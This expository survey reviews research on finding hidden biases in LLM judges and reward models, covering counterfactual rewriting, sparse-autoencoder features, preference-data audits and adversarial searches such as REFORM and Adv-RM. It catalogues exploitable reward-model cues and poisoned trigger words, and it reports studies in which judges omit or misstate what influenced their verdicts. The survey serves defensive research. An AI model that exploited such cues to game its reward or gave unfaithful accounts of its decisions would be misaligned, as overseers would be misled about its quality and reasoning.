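The counts probably overstate the number of separate preferences, because some of the names overlap. One of Qwen3-8B's 14 biases, length bias, was already in the starting library. The other 13 include both "educational value bias" and "educational bias", and both "action bias" and "actionable information bias". Elaboration bias, explanation bias and information bias all describe a liking for detail. The 13 new names probably cover about seven or eight preferences.

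The list for Qwen2.5-1.5B includes opposite biases, such as preferences for both simpler and more complex explanations. Both could be real if they apply to different questions, just as triple spaces raised the reward on some topics and lowered it on others. Alternatively, the rewriting may have made the answers more persuasive in both cases.

Some of the names don't describe attributes. "Algorithm misidentification bias" refers to a case in which the judge mistook two programs for a famous method of finding prime numbers, and "numerical bias" covers errors in calculation. A rewriter can't add either of these to an answer as it can add a list. Rewriting answers for numerical bias still raised Qwen3-8B's error rate from 37.1% to 41.3%, which is another reason to suspect that the rewriting itself causes some of the increase in errors.

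The teacher's instructions partly explain these names. They include a question about whether a cognitive bias caused the error, which invites terms from psychology such as confirmation bias, and they give length bias as a worked example with a full definition. In one experiment, Lai and colleagues replaced the seven starting biases with five social ones, including gender and racial stereotypes, and ran one round of the search on three judges. The search reported length bias for all three, but the definitions match the worked example word for word, so the result is weak evidence that the search can rediscover a known bias.

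Almost none of the biases from that experiment were social, and Lai and colleagues suggest that social biases hardly affect these judges. But social biases might affect the verdicts without appearing in the explanations. In *The Judge Who Never Admits*, Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026) show that judges often leave out what influenced them. They attached invented labels to pairs of answers, such as a date of 1950 for one and 2025 for the other, and then swapped the labels. On creative writing, swapping the dates changed how often Claude 3 Haiku chose the first answer by 71 percentage points, but its explanations never mentioned the dates. For GPT-4o on factual questions, the change was 30 points, and its explanations never mentioned the dates either. Two open models mentioned the dates in about half of their explanations on factual questions, but rarely or never on creative writing.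 The labels were not part of the answers, so judges may mention influences from the text itself more often.

Explanations can also give the wrong cause. In *Faithful or Fabricated?*, Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026) showed judges pairs of summaries with true, false or meaningless labels about their origin. The judges' explanations shifted towards the labels, even though the summaries stayed the same.

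BiasScope's test on JudgeBench can reject a bias that the judge's explanation wrongly suggests, but it can't find one that was never proposed. For example, a judge that favored triple spaces would be unlikely to cite them in its explanation, so the search would miss the bias unless the teacher noticed the spacing in the answers.

### Training a model to explain reward gaps

RewardExplainer (He et al., September 2026) works on ordinary reward models and doesn't depend on a model's account of its own decisions. A separate small language model, the explainer, proposes what the reward model favored, and changes in reward determine which proposals count as correct.

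The explainer first learns to imitate GPT-4o, which reads 4,825 pairs of responses and writes short descriptions of why one response may have received a higher reward than the other. The explainer then produces several sets of explanations for each of 4,000 pairs, and He and colleagues test these by editing the responses.

Before any editing, a language model checks that the higher-scoring response clearly shows the described behavior and that the lower-scoring response shows it less or not at all. It also marks the relevant phrases. A rewriter then makes the same two edits as in the test of GPT-4o's proposals, adding the behavior to the lower-scoring response y^L and removing it from the higher-scoring response y^H. Explanation m passes only if both edits move the reward as predicted:

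$$r(x, y^{L}_{+m}) > r(x, y^{L}) \quad \text{and} \quad r(x, y^{H}_{-m}) < r(x, y^{H})$$

In one example, the prompt is "Why can cattle fly?" and the proposed explanation is that the better response answers directly before giving context. When the rewriter added a plain statement that cattle cannot fly to the start of the lower-scoring response, its reward rose from 0.30 to 3.03. When the rewriter removed the direct opening from the other response, its reward fell from 7.06 to 5.75. The explanation passed, but directness may not explain the whole change in reward. The lower-scoring response had contained a muddled remark about cattle having wings, so the new opening also made its answer clearer. Requiring both edits to work reduces this problem somewhat, because a side effect would have to raise the reward in one edit and lower it in the other to produce the same result.

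He and colleagues then use the results to train the explainer with direct preference optimization (DPO), a way of training a language model on pairs of better and worse outputs. For each pair of responses, the explanations that passed form a set M⁺ and an equal number of failed ones form a set M⁻. Training minimises

$$L = -\log \sigma\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi(M^{+}\mid z)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(M^{+}\mid z)} - \log\frac{\pi(M^{-}\mid z)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(M^{-}\mid z)}\right]\right)$$

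where z is the prompt with its two responses, π is the explainer, π_ref is the explainer as it was after the imitation stage, and β is 0.1. The formula has the same shape as the Bradley–Terry loss, but in place of rewards it compares how much more likely each set of explanations has become since the imitation stage. The loss falls as the explainer moves probability from explanations that failed to explanations that passed. Once trained, it can explain a new pair without any editing.

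He and colleagues tested the explainer on 300 new pairs, with three explanations for each. On the reward model FsfairX, 48.4% of their best explainer's explanations passed in both directions, compared with 35.6% of GPT-4o's. The same explainer's rate was 32.3% after the imitation stage, so the improvement came from the reward feedback. The gains over GPT-4o were smaller on the other two reward models. For RM-Mistral-7B, three training runs with different random seeds gave rates between 42.9% and 44.5%, so the result doesn't seem to depend on the choice of seed.

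Any change in the right direction counts as a success, so about a quarter of the explanations would pass both tests even if each edit raised or lowered the reward at random. After training, more than half of the explanations for FsfairX still failed at least one test.

The explanations did much better on another measure: a language model given an explanation and the two responses could tell which one FsfairX had scored higher 91.6% of the time. The gap between this and 48.4% shows that an explanation can describe a real difference between two responses, and even point to the higher-scored one, without identifying what affects the reward model's scores.

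### Six mechanisms and where they came from

An explanation of a reward can describe a desirable preference rather than a bias. He et al. grouped the explanations for 100 pairs into 15 general preferences of RM-Mistral-7B, and several are desirable, such as the preferences for answering directly, breaking a process into steps and correcting a false premise.

To find biases, He and colleagues applied the explainer to 50 response pairs that RM-Mistral-7B had scored. They kept an explanation only if it passed both edits and the reward model had given the higher score to the response that people liked less. GPT-5.5 then filtered these explanations and grouped them into six "mechanisms", which the researchers describe as potential reward hacking.

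How new the six are depends partly on which biases the explainer encountered in training. About a fifth of its training examples came from two datasets built around known biases. One is PreferenceHack, from *Activation Reward Models for Few-Shot Model Alignment* (2025), in which GPT-4o-mini made wrong answers longer, more structured or more positive. The other covers the five traits that Bharadwaj and colleagues studied, including jargon, sycophancy and vagueness. The instructions to GPT-4o for the imitation stage also named possible shortcuts: unnecessary length, redundancy, formatting, structure, prestige language, confidence and validation.

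He and colleagues illustrate the six mechanisms with edits to a single answer, "You can expect around 70% accuracy." The table lists each one next to the most similar item in the datasets or instructions.

| Mechanism | Edit to the answer | Nearest relative in the training material |
|---|---|---|
| Verbosity padding | Repeats the estimate in a second sentence | Length and redundancy |
| Polished prestige style | Changes "expect" to "anticipate" | Jargon and prestige language |
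| Contextual mirroring | Restates the earlier accuracy from the question | Validation and sycophancy, in part |
| Scope broadening | Brings up precision and recall | Vagueness, in part |
| Assertive decisiveness | Changes "can expect" to "should expect" | Confidence |
| Credibility through quantified uncertainty | Adds "roughly 80–90% confidence" | None close |

Verbosity padding, polished prestige style and assertive decisiveness are mostly new names for items in the instructions. Assertiveness is also one of the 12 biases in JudgeBiasBench, which *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) introduced. Contextual mirroring and scope broadening are more specific than the biases they most resemble. Scope broadening, for instance, means adding related topics that the user didn't ask about, which a response can do without being vague.

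Quantified uncertainty is the best candidate for a new discovery, but in the example the rewriter invented the confidence level of 80–90%. The user had mentioned a variation of about two points between runs, which gives no basis for that figure. A reward model should not favor invented statistics, but it may be right to favor a justified margin of error.

The overlap with known biases weakens the claim that the method finds biases without predefined categories, since the explainer's training material may have shaped what it looked for and how it described what it found. But the overlap doesn't mean that the six are wrong. The underlying explanations had to move RM-Mistral-7B's rewards in both directions, and the explainer's earlier training can't make a reward model respond to an edit.

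There is also little evidence for each mechanism. If RM-Mistral-7B disagreed with people on a quarter of the 50 pairs, all six mechanisms would have come from only 12 or 13 pairs. He et al. later used the mechanisms for debiasing but don't report how much each one changes reward on average on new prompts, so it is unclear which are strong and which are trivial. Disagreement over a whole response also doesn't show that people disliked the behavior in question, since they may have rejected a padded answer because it was wrong.

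A direct test of novelty would be to retrain the explainer without the two known-bias datasets or the named shortcuts and see which of the six it still finds. He et al. report no such test.

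## Looking for biases in a reward model's internal features

RewardExplainer and the search by Wang and colleagues can test a bias only after a language model has described it. Looking inside the reward model avoids this restriction. A reward model turns the prompt and response into long lists of numbers before scoring them, and anything in the response that affects the score must affect these numbers first. If researchers can split the numbers into meaningful parts and sort the parts by their effect on the score, a preference for triple spaces could rank near the top even though nobody would have proposed it.

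Most studies of this kind start with a preference that the researchers already care about, such as one for Markdown formatting, and locate the parts of the model responsible for it. This can help remove a known bias, but it doesn't help developers find others.

### How much each feature adds to the reward

A language model processes text in layers, and at each layer it represents every token by a list of numbers called a hidden state. In Llama-3.1-8B, the basis of many open reward models, the list has 4,096 numbers. A single number rarely means anything on its own, so a sparse autoencoder rewrites the hidden state h as a sum of features:

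$$h \approx b + \sum_i f_i\, d_i$$

Each feature has a direction d_i, which is a fixed list of numbers as long as h, and an activation f_i, which is zero when the feature is absent and grows with its strength. b is a constant. The dictionary often holds tens of thousands of features, but only a few dozen or a few hundred are active at once. Training makes the sum match h as closely as possible while keeping most activations at zero. Researchers hope each feature will then represent one thing they can describe.

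The reward head, which produces the score, is usually linear. It multiplies each number in the last token's hidden state by a learned weight and adds up the results, so r = w · h + c. Replacing h with the sum of features gives

$$r \approx (w \cdot b + c) + \sum_i f_i\,(d_i \cdot w)$$

The part in the first brackets is the same for every response. Feature i contributes its activation times the dot product of its direction and the head's weights.

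In an invented example, a reward model's hidden state has only two numbers, with weights w = (2, 1) and no constants. Response A ends with an offer of further help, while Response B makes no offer but answers the question a little more directly.

| Feature | Direction | Dot product with w | Activation in A | Contribution to A | Activation in B | Contribution to B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers directly | (0.6, 0.8) | 2.0 | 1.5 | 3.0 | 1.8 | 3.6 |
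| Offers further help | (0.8, −0.6) | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 | 0 |
| Expresses uncertainty | (−0.6, 0.8) | −0.4 | 0.5 | −0.2 | 0.5 | −0.2 |

The contributions add up to 3.6 for A and 3.4 for B. Without its closing offer, A would score 2.8 and lose. If the reward model had actually given A a score of 3.9, the missing 0.3 would come from the part of the hidden state that the features fail to capture, and a bias there could go unnoticed.

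This formula applies only to the hidden state that the reward head takes as input. A feature in an earlier layer affects the reward through the layers after it. For those features, researchers replace w with the gradient of the reward, which measures how the reward would respond to a small change in the hidden state at that layer. This method, known as attribution patching, quickly estimates the effect of every feature at once.

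### Naming a feature and switching it off

A new feature has only a number, so researchers label it by collecting the passages in which it is most active and asking a language model what they have in common. The label can be misleading. *SteerRM* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes a feature that GPT-4o-mini labeled as marking sections about an item's key attributes, but the passages show that it responds to the double asterisks that make text bold in Markdown. A developer who read only the label might mistake this formatting feature for one that tracks useful content.

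To test whether a feature affects the reward, researchers set its activation to zero, run the rest of the reward model as usual, and see how the score changes. In the invented example, switching off the "offers further help" feature would give B the higher score. This would show that the feature affects the reward, but not that its label is right. To test the label, researchers have to add the named trait to new responses and check whether the feature's activation and the reward both change.

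Features can also improve counterfactual pairs. If a rewriter deletes a closing offer and the punctuation features also change, the researcher knows that the edit altered more than it should have.

### An early search without a list

Riggs and Brinkmann (2024), in *Interpreting Preference Models w/ Sparse Autoencoders*, came close to an open-ended search. They studied a reward model with about 7 billion parameters, trained on HH, Anthropic's dataset of human preferences. They trained sparse autoencoders with about 32,000 features each on six of the model's layers. They then selected the 2,000 response pairs with the largest reward gaps from a set of about 155,000. They used attribution patching to pick out 300 important features and switched these off one at a time.

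Riggs and Brinkmann found several surprising features. The reward model penalized web addresses so heavily that a response with an invented address scored below an unrelated fact about Paris. It also penalized repeated text and the phrase "I don't know". It rewarded admitting a mistake and telling the user that they were right, a form of sycophancy. Adding "Thank you. No problem!" to a correct answer about the capital of France also raised the score. The researchers used these features to write text that earned high rewards without being a better answer.

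Lower rewards for web addresses and higher rewards for thanks are the kind of bias that a prepared list would probably miss. But the features never accounted for all of the effect. For example, switching off three features for admitting a mistake lowered the reward of responses that admitted one, but it was still higher than the reward of responses without the admission. Riggs and Brinkmann also found features for famous names and films that they couldn't use to raise the reward. And they didn't compare the method with reading high-scoring responses and testing whatever stood out, which might have revealed the same phrases with less work.

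### A reward model built from features

Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, removed the problem of the missing part by building a new kind of reward model, called SARM. They trained a sparse autoencoder on a middle layer of a Llama model, discarded all the later layers, and attached the reward head directly to the features. The reward is then exactly

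$$r(x,y) = \sum_i f_i\, w_i$$

with one learned weight w_i per feature in place of the dot product. Nothing outside the dictionary can affect the score. This didn't seem to make the model less accurate. On RewardBench 2, a version with about 4 billion parameters scored 73.6, compared with 71.8 for a Skywork model almost twice its size.

GPT-4o labelled the features, and those that Zhang and colleagues present look sensible. Features for calculations, programming and ethical considerations have positive weights, while those for harmful advice and offensive language have negative ones. Yet one of the three passages shown for the "ethical considerations" feature is a stock closing line that invites further questions. The feature may partly reward polite endings, much as the Skywork model that Wang and colleagues examined rewarded "Hope this helps!". Someone looking for unlisted biases would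 follow up such mismatches between a label and its passages, but Zhang and colleagues were more interested in showing that developers can adjust the model.

In SARM, changing the weight of the feature most closely associated with safe responses raised rewards for good responses to harmful requests and barely changed them for other responses. SARM adds up the features' contributions to compute a reward, so the reward had to change wherever the feature was active. The informative finding is that the feature was seldom active in other responses.

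*SparseRM* (2025) also builds a reward model from sparse features, chosen because they separate preferred from rejected responses. For TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, the ten most prominent features include one for remarks that something is wrong or untrue and another for concluding or summarizing statements. The first is clearly related to truthfulness, but the second could be a shortcut.

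### Finding features for a known purpose

Shi, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *SAFER*, looked for the features that a reward model uses to judge safety. They trained two small Llama reward models on about 102,000 pairs of responses concerned with safety, and a sparse autoencoder with 16,384 features on each. They then scored every feature by how much more active it was in chosen responses than in rejected ones:

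$$s_i = \frac{a_i^{+} - a_i^{-}}{a_i^{+} + a_i^{-} + C}$$

Here a_i⁺ and a_i⁻ are the feature's total activations in the chosen and rejected responses, and C keeps rarely active features from getting extreme scores. GPT-4o rated how relevant the top features were to safety, and Shi and colleagues kept the 32 highest-rated features.

To check that these features track safety, the researchers used them to find the training pairs that taught safety most clearly, reversed those pairs' labels, and retrained the reward model. Reversing only 0.5% of the labels lowered the smaller model's accuracy on safety from 92.3% to 83.1%, while its accuracy on ordinary chat stayed at about 89%. Reversing the same number of labels at random did not lower accuracy.

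A contrast between good and bad responses can still find features that reflect something other than quality. *Reward-Informed Sparse Autoencoders and the Solution-Completeness Confound* (Nagilla, Manta and colleagues, 2026) compared 1,000 high-reward attempts at reasoning problems with 1,000 low-reward ones. The researchers trained a sparse autoencoder on a language model's internal activity as the model read these attempts. A selected group of features separated the two sets well, scoring 0.79 on a scale where 1 is perfect separation and 0 is none. That score alone did not show that the features represented good reasoning.

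But a simple classifier that used only words and phrases also separated the sets, with an AUC of 0.83 (chance is 0.5 and perfect is 1). Three crude cues reached an AUC of 0.70. These were the length of the text, whether it closed its reasoning section, and whether it put a final answer in a box. Of the high-reward attempts, 99% had a boxed answer, compared with 69% of the others. Nagilla and colleagues conclude that the features mostly reflected whether a solution was complete. The figure for the three cues is imprecise, and the study examined an ordinary language model rather than a reward model. But any method that selects features by contrasting chosen with rejected responses faces the same problem, and comparing the features with simple measures of the text is an easy way to check for it.

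Shi and colleagues' rating step gives some protection, because it discards features that separate the responses but have nothing to do with safety. Someone looking for unlisted biases, however, would want to see those discarded features, because a discovery tool should report features that distinguish chosen from rejected responses for no good reason.

Sun and colleagues instead used counterfactual pairs, which isolate a single difference much better. They generated 500 pairs of responses with the same words, but only one response in each pair had Markdown formatting. They ranked the reward model's features by how much more active each was in the formatted version and how consistent the difference was, then switched off the top ten whenever the model scored a response. Most of the formatting features were in the first few layers.

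They tested this on six reward models with RM-Bench, which has a hard set where the wrong answer is better formatted, an easy set where the right answer is better formatted, and a normal set where both are formatted the same way. Accuracy rose by 7.3 points on the hard set and fell by 5.1 on the easy set, as one would expect if the models had stopped using formatting as a clue. It fell by 1.0 point on the normal set, so the models' other judgements seem to have become only slightly less accurate.

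A simpler method worked far worse. Sun and colleagues computed the average difference between the hidden states of formatted and plain responses and subtracted it at each target layer. One Skywork model's accuracy then rose from 47.3% to 81.5% on the hard set but fell from 88.9% to 20.8% on the easy set, so the model had apparently switched from favoring formatted text to favoring plain text. Sun and colleagues conclude that debiasing requires sparse features, but a smaller subtraction might have done less damage.

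A feature responsible for a bias in one reward model may also play a different role in another. Sun and colleagues took the features they had found in the Skywork model and switched them off in a reward model called Tulu. Tulu's accuracy on the easy set fell from 91.9% to 54.2%, and its average accuracy fell from 66.5% to 60.0%. Switching off features chosen for Tulu itself had raised its average accuracy to 68.1%.

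### Detecting unstable preferences

*Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) examines reward models whose preferences reverse when the wording changes but the substance doesn't. The researchers paraphrased the words that most affected the reward, added a warning to the better response and praise to the worse one, or inserted a trigger word that a reward model had been deliberately poisoned to respond to. They kept only cases in which the change reversed a correct preference. They then used a classifier to try to tell changed pairs from original ones, based on either hidden states or sparse features. They also tried to restore the correct preference by suppressing the features that the changes had activated, or by training a small correction based on all the features.

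| Change (reward model) | Detected from hidden states | Detected from features | Restored by suppressing features | Restored by trained correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase (Skywork-V2 Llama 8B) | 50.9% | 94.6% | 29.5% | 20.5% |
| Praise and warnings (Skywork-V2 Llama 8B) | 68.9% | 93.9% | 25.2% | 81.3% |
| Trigger word (poisoned 7B model) | 54.3% | 92.7% | 95.1% | 21.3% |

These results are for the HH data. It is surprising that features work better for detection than the raw hidden states, because the autoencoder computes them from those states and can't add information. This may be partly because the researchers averaged over all the tokens in a response. A feature active on a single word can still be detectable after averaging, while a similar signal in the raw hidden states can be obscured by other signals.

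Suppressing features worked very well for the trigger word, which strongly activates a few of them, but much less well for paraphrases, whose effect is spread over many. It also lowered the Skywork model's accuracy on RewardBench 2 from 87.0% to about 81%, while the trained correction barely changed it. A bias spread over many features would also be hard to find by ranking features individually. The classifier learned from changes that the researchers had designed, so it recognizes known weaknesses rather than finding new ones.

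### Why new biases have been rare

None of these later studies reports a bias as surprising as triple spaces, partly because most of them looked only for features related to safety or formatting. The lack of such findings is consistent with Wang and colleagues' disappointing first experiments with sparse autoencoders.

The method also has weaknesses. Sun and colleagues used ready-made autoencoders trained on the original Llama model, and these represented the reward models' hidden states well only in the first ten layers. Even there, replacing the hidden state with the autoencoder's approximation changed the reward by 0.65 to 1.14. Training an autoencoder on the reward model itself should help, but it takes more compute. Some biases may also not correspond to a simple direction. Fein and colleagues could reduce some reward model failures with a linear change to the internal activity, but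 not others.

### Scoring every one-word answer

Researchers can also search exhaustively without looking inside the model. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) used ten open reward models to score every possible single-token answer to the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" They scored about 128,000 answers for models based on Llama 3 and 256,000 for those based on Gemma, including word fragments, emoji and bits of code, so they did not have to guess which ones might get strange scores.

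The highest-ranked words were mostly unsurprising, such as "love" and "freedom", but the bottoms of the rankings were more worrying. One Llama-based model gave "homosexuals" its second-lowest score, below "jihadists" and almost every fragment of code. Christian and colleagues also compared the models with Elo Everything, a website whose users choose between pairs of people, things and concepts. Out of about 7,500 items, "Black people" ranked around 200th among users but around 6,600th on average among the reward models. The users aren't a representative sample and saw pictures alongside the names, but these differences can hardly explain so large a gap.

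Christian and colleagues suggest that training for harmlessness may have caused the low scores, because names of minority groups appear disproportionately often in rejected responses. If so, the reward models have learned to penalize the groups' names rather than insults against them. This is a good example of an unanticipated bias. However, a one-word answer to an odd question differs greatly from what a chatbot normally writes, so a low score here doesn't show that the same model would penalize a thoughtful paragraph that mentions the group.

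They also found that the models tended to give common words higher scores, and they suspect this preference comes from the underlying language models. The evidence is mixed. Before they accounted for how positive each word was, the effect was significant in all ten models when the question asked for the "best" thing and in seven when it asked for the "worst". Afterwards, it was significant in two models for "best" and eight for "worst".

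### Reading the preference data

Another approach is to look for unexpected preferences in the data before training a reward model on it. *Inverse Constitutional AI* (Findeis et al., 2025) compresses a set of human choices into a short list of written principles that help a language model reproduce those choices. One use of these principles is to detect biases in the annotations. As in the search by Wang and colleagues, a language model must first propose each principle.

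Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, use a sparse autoencoder instead. They convert each response into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and subtract one response's embedding from the other's. The autoencoder learns 32 features that describe these differences, with about four active in any pair. GPT-5 labels each feature from five examples. A second language model then applies the label to 300 new pairs, and Movva and colleagues discard the feature if the results don't match its activations. Finally, they estimate how much each feature changes a response's chance of being preferred, with length held constant.

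They applied this to seven datasets. The table shows some of the features they found.

| Dataset | Feature of the response | Change in win rate, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Community Alignment | Emphasizes sustainability | −34 |
| Community Alignment | Gives practical steps rather than advice on mindset | +17 |
| LMArena | Refuses the request | −31 |
| LMArena | Uses Markdown formatting | +19 |
| HH | Goes along with a violent or illegal request | −14 |
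| Reddit | Uses informal language or slang | +7 |

Sustainability has the largest effect in the table, though few people would have listed it as a suspected bias. Preferences also differ between datasets. Annotators for HH preferred responses that refused harmful requests, while users of LMArena, a website for comparing chatbots, tended to vote against refusals, so combining the two datasets may train a reward model on contradictory preferences. When Movva and colleagues corrected the labels of harmful examples in the LMArena data, safety on RewardBench 2 improved by 37% with no loss in overall performance.

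The features capture about two thirds of what a full reward model can learn about people's choices, measured by improvement over guessing. They also matched 60% of the explanations annotators wrote for their own choices, compared with 33% for randomly chosen inactive features. But these are correlations, and Movva and colleagues say they can't be sure that a feature caused people to choose a response. They add that a model can learn the feature whether or not it did. They also left out questions with objectively correct answers, where embeddings are unlikely to show which response is right.

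*UNMASK* does cover such questions, using formal tests of the text. It found that opening like a teacher predicted which response was preferred in the math portion of RewardBench 2, and that Markdown headers predicted this in the factual accuracy portion.

A reward model may not learn a pattern in its training data, or may learn an exaggerated version of it, as seems to have happened with jargon and lists in the study by Bharadwaj and colleagues. To test whether, and how strongly, a reward model learns the dislike of sustainability, researchers would have to train one on Community Alignment and test it on counterfactual pairs, such as travel tips with and without a mention of the environment.

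## Searching for responses that a reward model overrates

Preference data can suggest what a reward model has learned, but two reward models trained on the same data can have different faults. Pathmanathan and Huang argue that the faults also depend on a model's architecture and training, so a list of attributes drawn up in advance won't reliably cover them. They use the reward model's own scores to guide how new responses are written, then keep the responses it scores incorrectly. This is a form of adversarial search, which means constructing inputs to make a model fail.

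A search for the highest reward would often end in a good response, because a decent reward model favors good responses. Finding overrated responses therefore also requires separate evidence that a response is bad, and the main methods get this evidence from different sources. Pathmanathan and Huang's method, REFORM, uses a policy trained to write bad responses. Adv-RM uses a second reward model that gives the same response a low score. Adversarial Reward Auditing trains a detector on the reward model's internal activity.

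### Steering a bad policy toward high rewards

Pathmanathan and Huang take a dataset of human preferences, swap the winner and loser in every pair, and train a language model on the result. If the original data favor refusing harmful requests, the model learns to comply with them.

The policy then writes a response one token at a time. At each step, the decoder (the program that chooses the next token) takes the policy's five most likely tokens and looks for the one that maximises

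$$r(x, [y_{<i}, t]) + \alpha \log \pi^{-}(t \mid x, y_{<i})$$

Here y_{<i} is the response so far, t is a candidate token, π⁻ is the policy trained on swapped preferences, and α balances the two terms. The first term favors tokens that raise the reward. The second favors tokens that are likely under π⁻, which keeps the text fluent and the content bad. The finished response counts as a failure if the reward model scores it above the good response in the original pair.

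In an invented example, a user asks how to win arguments with a partner, and the response so far is "The best way is to". The table shows three of the five candidates, with α set to 0.5.

| Next token | Probability under the bad policy | Reward so far | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| mock | 0.40 | 0.4 | −0.06 |
| ignore | 0.30 | 0.9 | 0.30 |
| gently | 0.10 | 1.2 | 0.05 |

The decoder picks "ignore". With α at zero it would have picked "gently", and the response might have turned into good advice.

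To find good responses that score too low, Pathmanathan and Huang use a policy π⁺ trained on the original preferences and minimise

$$r(x, [y_{<i}, t]) - \alpha \log \pi^{+}(t \mid x, y_{<i})$$

This counts as a failure if the finished response scores below the bad response in the original pair.

Both searches use the reward model to score unfinished responses, although it was trained on complete ones. Pathmanathan and Huang acknowledge that this is theoretically imperfect but cite earlier work in which it succeeded. The searches need five reward scores per token, or 1,000 for a 200-token response, but no calls to a larger language model.

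Some of the failures are serious. When a user asked how to make a partner feel inferior, a reward model based on Qwen 2.5 14B gave 0.50 to a response that advised against it. REFORM found a response recommending mockery and even physical abuse that scored 4.16. Safe responses can also be underrated. A refusal in Chinese to explain how to sell LSD to a police officer scored −0.60, while a response full of sales tips scored 1.23.

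Pathmanathan and Huang found such Chinese refusals with the Qwen reward model but not with one based on Mistral 7B, which they take as a sign that the search adapts to the reward model. But their published code passes tokens directly from the policy to the reward model, so the two must share a vocabulary. The policy used with the Qwen reward model was therefore presumably also a Qwen model. Qwen models are more likely to propose Chinese tokens, so the difference could come from the policy rather than the reward model.

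Pathmanathan and Huang compared REFORM with random edits by a language model and with the attribute-based prompting of Jiang and colleagues. They checked whether each new response was readable, whether Gemini 2.5 and GPT-4 still considered it as harmful or harmless as the original, and whether the reward model misjudged it. REFORM was better at finding good responses that scored too low, which both alternatives mostly failed to find. It was no better at finding bad responses that scored too high. Letting the decoder choose among ten or more tokens found more of these but made the text less readable.

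This weakens the case for using REFORM to find overrated traits. A policy in training learns to produce whatever the reward model overrates, so the failures on which REFORM had no advantage are the ones most likely to become common in the policy's responses.

### Retraining on the failures

REFORM also uses the failures to repair the reward model. Pathmanathan and Huang select the 5% of training pairs with the lowest Bradley–Terry loss, the ones the reward model ranks most confidently. They chose these because their earlier work suggested that such pairs influence training the most. For each pair, they generate a good response that scores too low and a bad one that scores too high, then add both to the training data with the correct ranking.

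On HH, this increased the data by 10%, from 42,537 pairs to 46,790. Pathmanathan and Huang therefore added two new pairs for each one selected, which is what they would have added if every attempt had produced a failure. But the search often didn't find overrated bad responses, so they may have kept some attempts that their procedure should have discarded.

They then trained a new reward model from scratch. Accuracy on ordinary HH test pairs fell from 63.28% to 62.69%, a difference of three pairs out of 512. On PKU Beavertails, another safety dataset, it fell from 68.75% to 67.01%. Fine-tuning the existing model on only the new pairs lowered accuracy on Beavertails to 51.51%, barely better than guessing.

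To test robustness, Pathmanathan and Huang had a Llama model rewrite the good responses in the test pairs by making them wordier or by capitalizing, repeating, or misspelling harmful words. They measured how much each change lowered the share of pairs that the reward model ranked correctly. On average, retraining reduced this drop by 35 to 45% across the Mistral and Qwen models. The exception was capitalization, where the retrained model did slightly worse.

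The test changes only good responses, so it can show that the reward model has stopped underrating clumsy but harmless text, but not that it has stopped overrating harmful text. The test also overlaps with the training data. Pathmanathan and Huang describe some of the failures they found as verbose, capitalized or misspelled, and these are three of the four changes in the test.

Some of the rewrites also deserved lower scores. In one, the Llama model padded out the user's question about the burka and ran it together with the answer in a single unfinished sentence, which the original reward model scored at −15.4. In another, it filled a response about cyberattacks with repeated words, and the original model's score fell from 3.3 to −8.4. The retrained model appears to have scored the clean version at 3.4 and the repetitive one at 8.75. This is a single example, but it suggests that retraining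 can turn an excessive penalty into an undeserved preference.

Pathmanathan and Huang address the concern that a reward model trained to tolerate garbled text will encourage policies to produce it. They argue that a policy starts out writing clean text and that training keeps it close to that starting point. Their experiments with best-of-16 selection and two kinds of policy training support this. The responses were about as readable as before and slightly less harmful. But this protection depends on the policy staying close to its starting point, so optimizing harder for reward would weaken it.

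### Using a second reward model to recognize bad responses

Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, introduced Adv-RM, which trains a policy with reinforcement learning to produce the failures. The policy learns from two reward models, the target r₁ and a second model r₂, both rescaled to have a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one. Its own reward is

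$$R_{\mathrm{adv}}(x,y) = \begin{cases} r_1(x,y) - \lambda\, r_2(x,y) & \text{if } r_1(x,y) > T(x) \\ r_1(x,y) - C & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

T(x) is the target's average score for the starting policy's responses to the prompt, and C is large enough that the second case is always worse than the first. Bukharin and colleagues tried values of λ from 8 to 12.

Suppose λ is 10 and T(x) is zero. The policy then gets a reward of −9 for a response that both models score at 1, but 30.5 for one that the target scores at 0.5 and the second model at −3. It therefore mostly learns to write responses that the second model scores low, while keeping the target's score above average. In an artificial setting where a larger reward model stood in for human preferences, 93% of attacks succeeded. Weighting the two models equally cut that share to 16%, and removing the threshold T(x) cut it to zero.

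Disagreement between reward models isn't always a sign of a bad response. Its correlation with quality was only −0.05 for ordinary responses in the artificial setting, but −0.70 for Adv-RM's responses, where the disagreement was much larger. Bukharin and colleagues therefore keep only responses with unusually large disagreement.

They attacked three leading reward models. An attack succeeded if the target preferred the new response to an ordinary one but the judge preferred the ordinary one.

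| Target | What the responses had in common | Success according to people | According to DeepSeek-R1 | According to Llama 405B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Gemma 27B | Repeated the prompt | 100% | 99% | 99% |
| Llama-Nemotron 70B | Gibberish in the middle of a long text | 83% | 71% | 24% |
| Nemotron-4 340B | No punctuation | 79% | 76% | 82% |

The human figures come from about 50 comparisons per method. By the same standard, an older attack that swaps words for synonyms and a policy trained for too long each succeeded less than a quarter of the time. The gap between people and Llama 405B on the second target matters because discovery tools often use a language model to judge which responses are bad. Bukharin and colleagues suggest that the same responses may also fool language model judges.

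Finding a different fault in each reward model supports the argument that faults depend on the model. Bukharin and colleagues also found that attacks on one target rarely worked on another, but the method partly explains this result. For two of the targets, the second reward model was Llama-Nemotron 70B, so the policy learned to write responses that this model scored low, and those responses could hardly have worked as attacks on it too.

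Bukharin and colleagues then added about 1,000 of the responses to the training data, each paired with an ordinary response labeled as better, and trained a new reward model. After two rounds, the attack no longer worked. A policy trained on the new reward model kept improving on its starting point for two to three times as many steps as one trained on a conventional reward model, and accuracy on RewardBench rose slightly, from 83.3% to 84.0%. The process took 672 GPU hours instead of 224. Adding more than about 1,000 responses made the results worse, which Bukharin and colleagues attribute to a lack of variety. A reinforcement learning policy tends to repeat whatever works, so thousands of its responses may illustrate only one or two faults.

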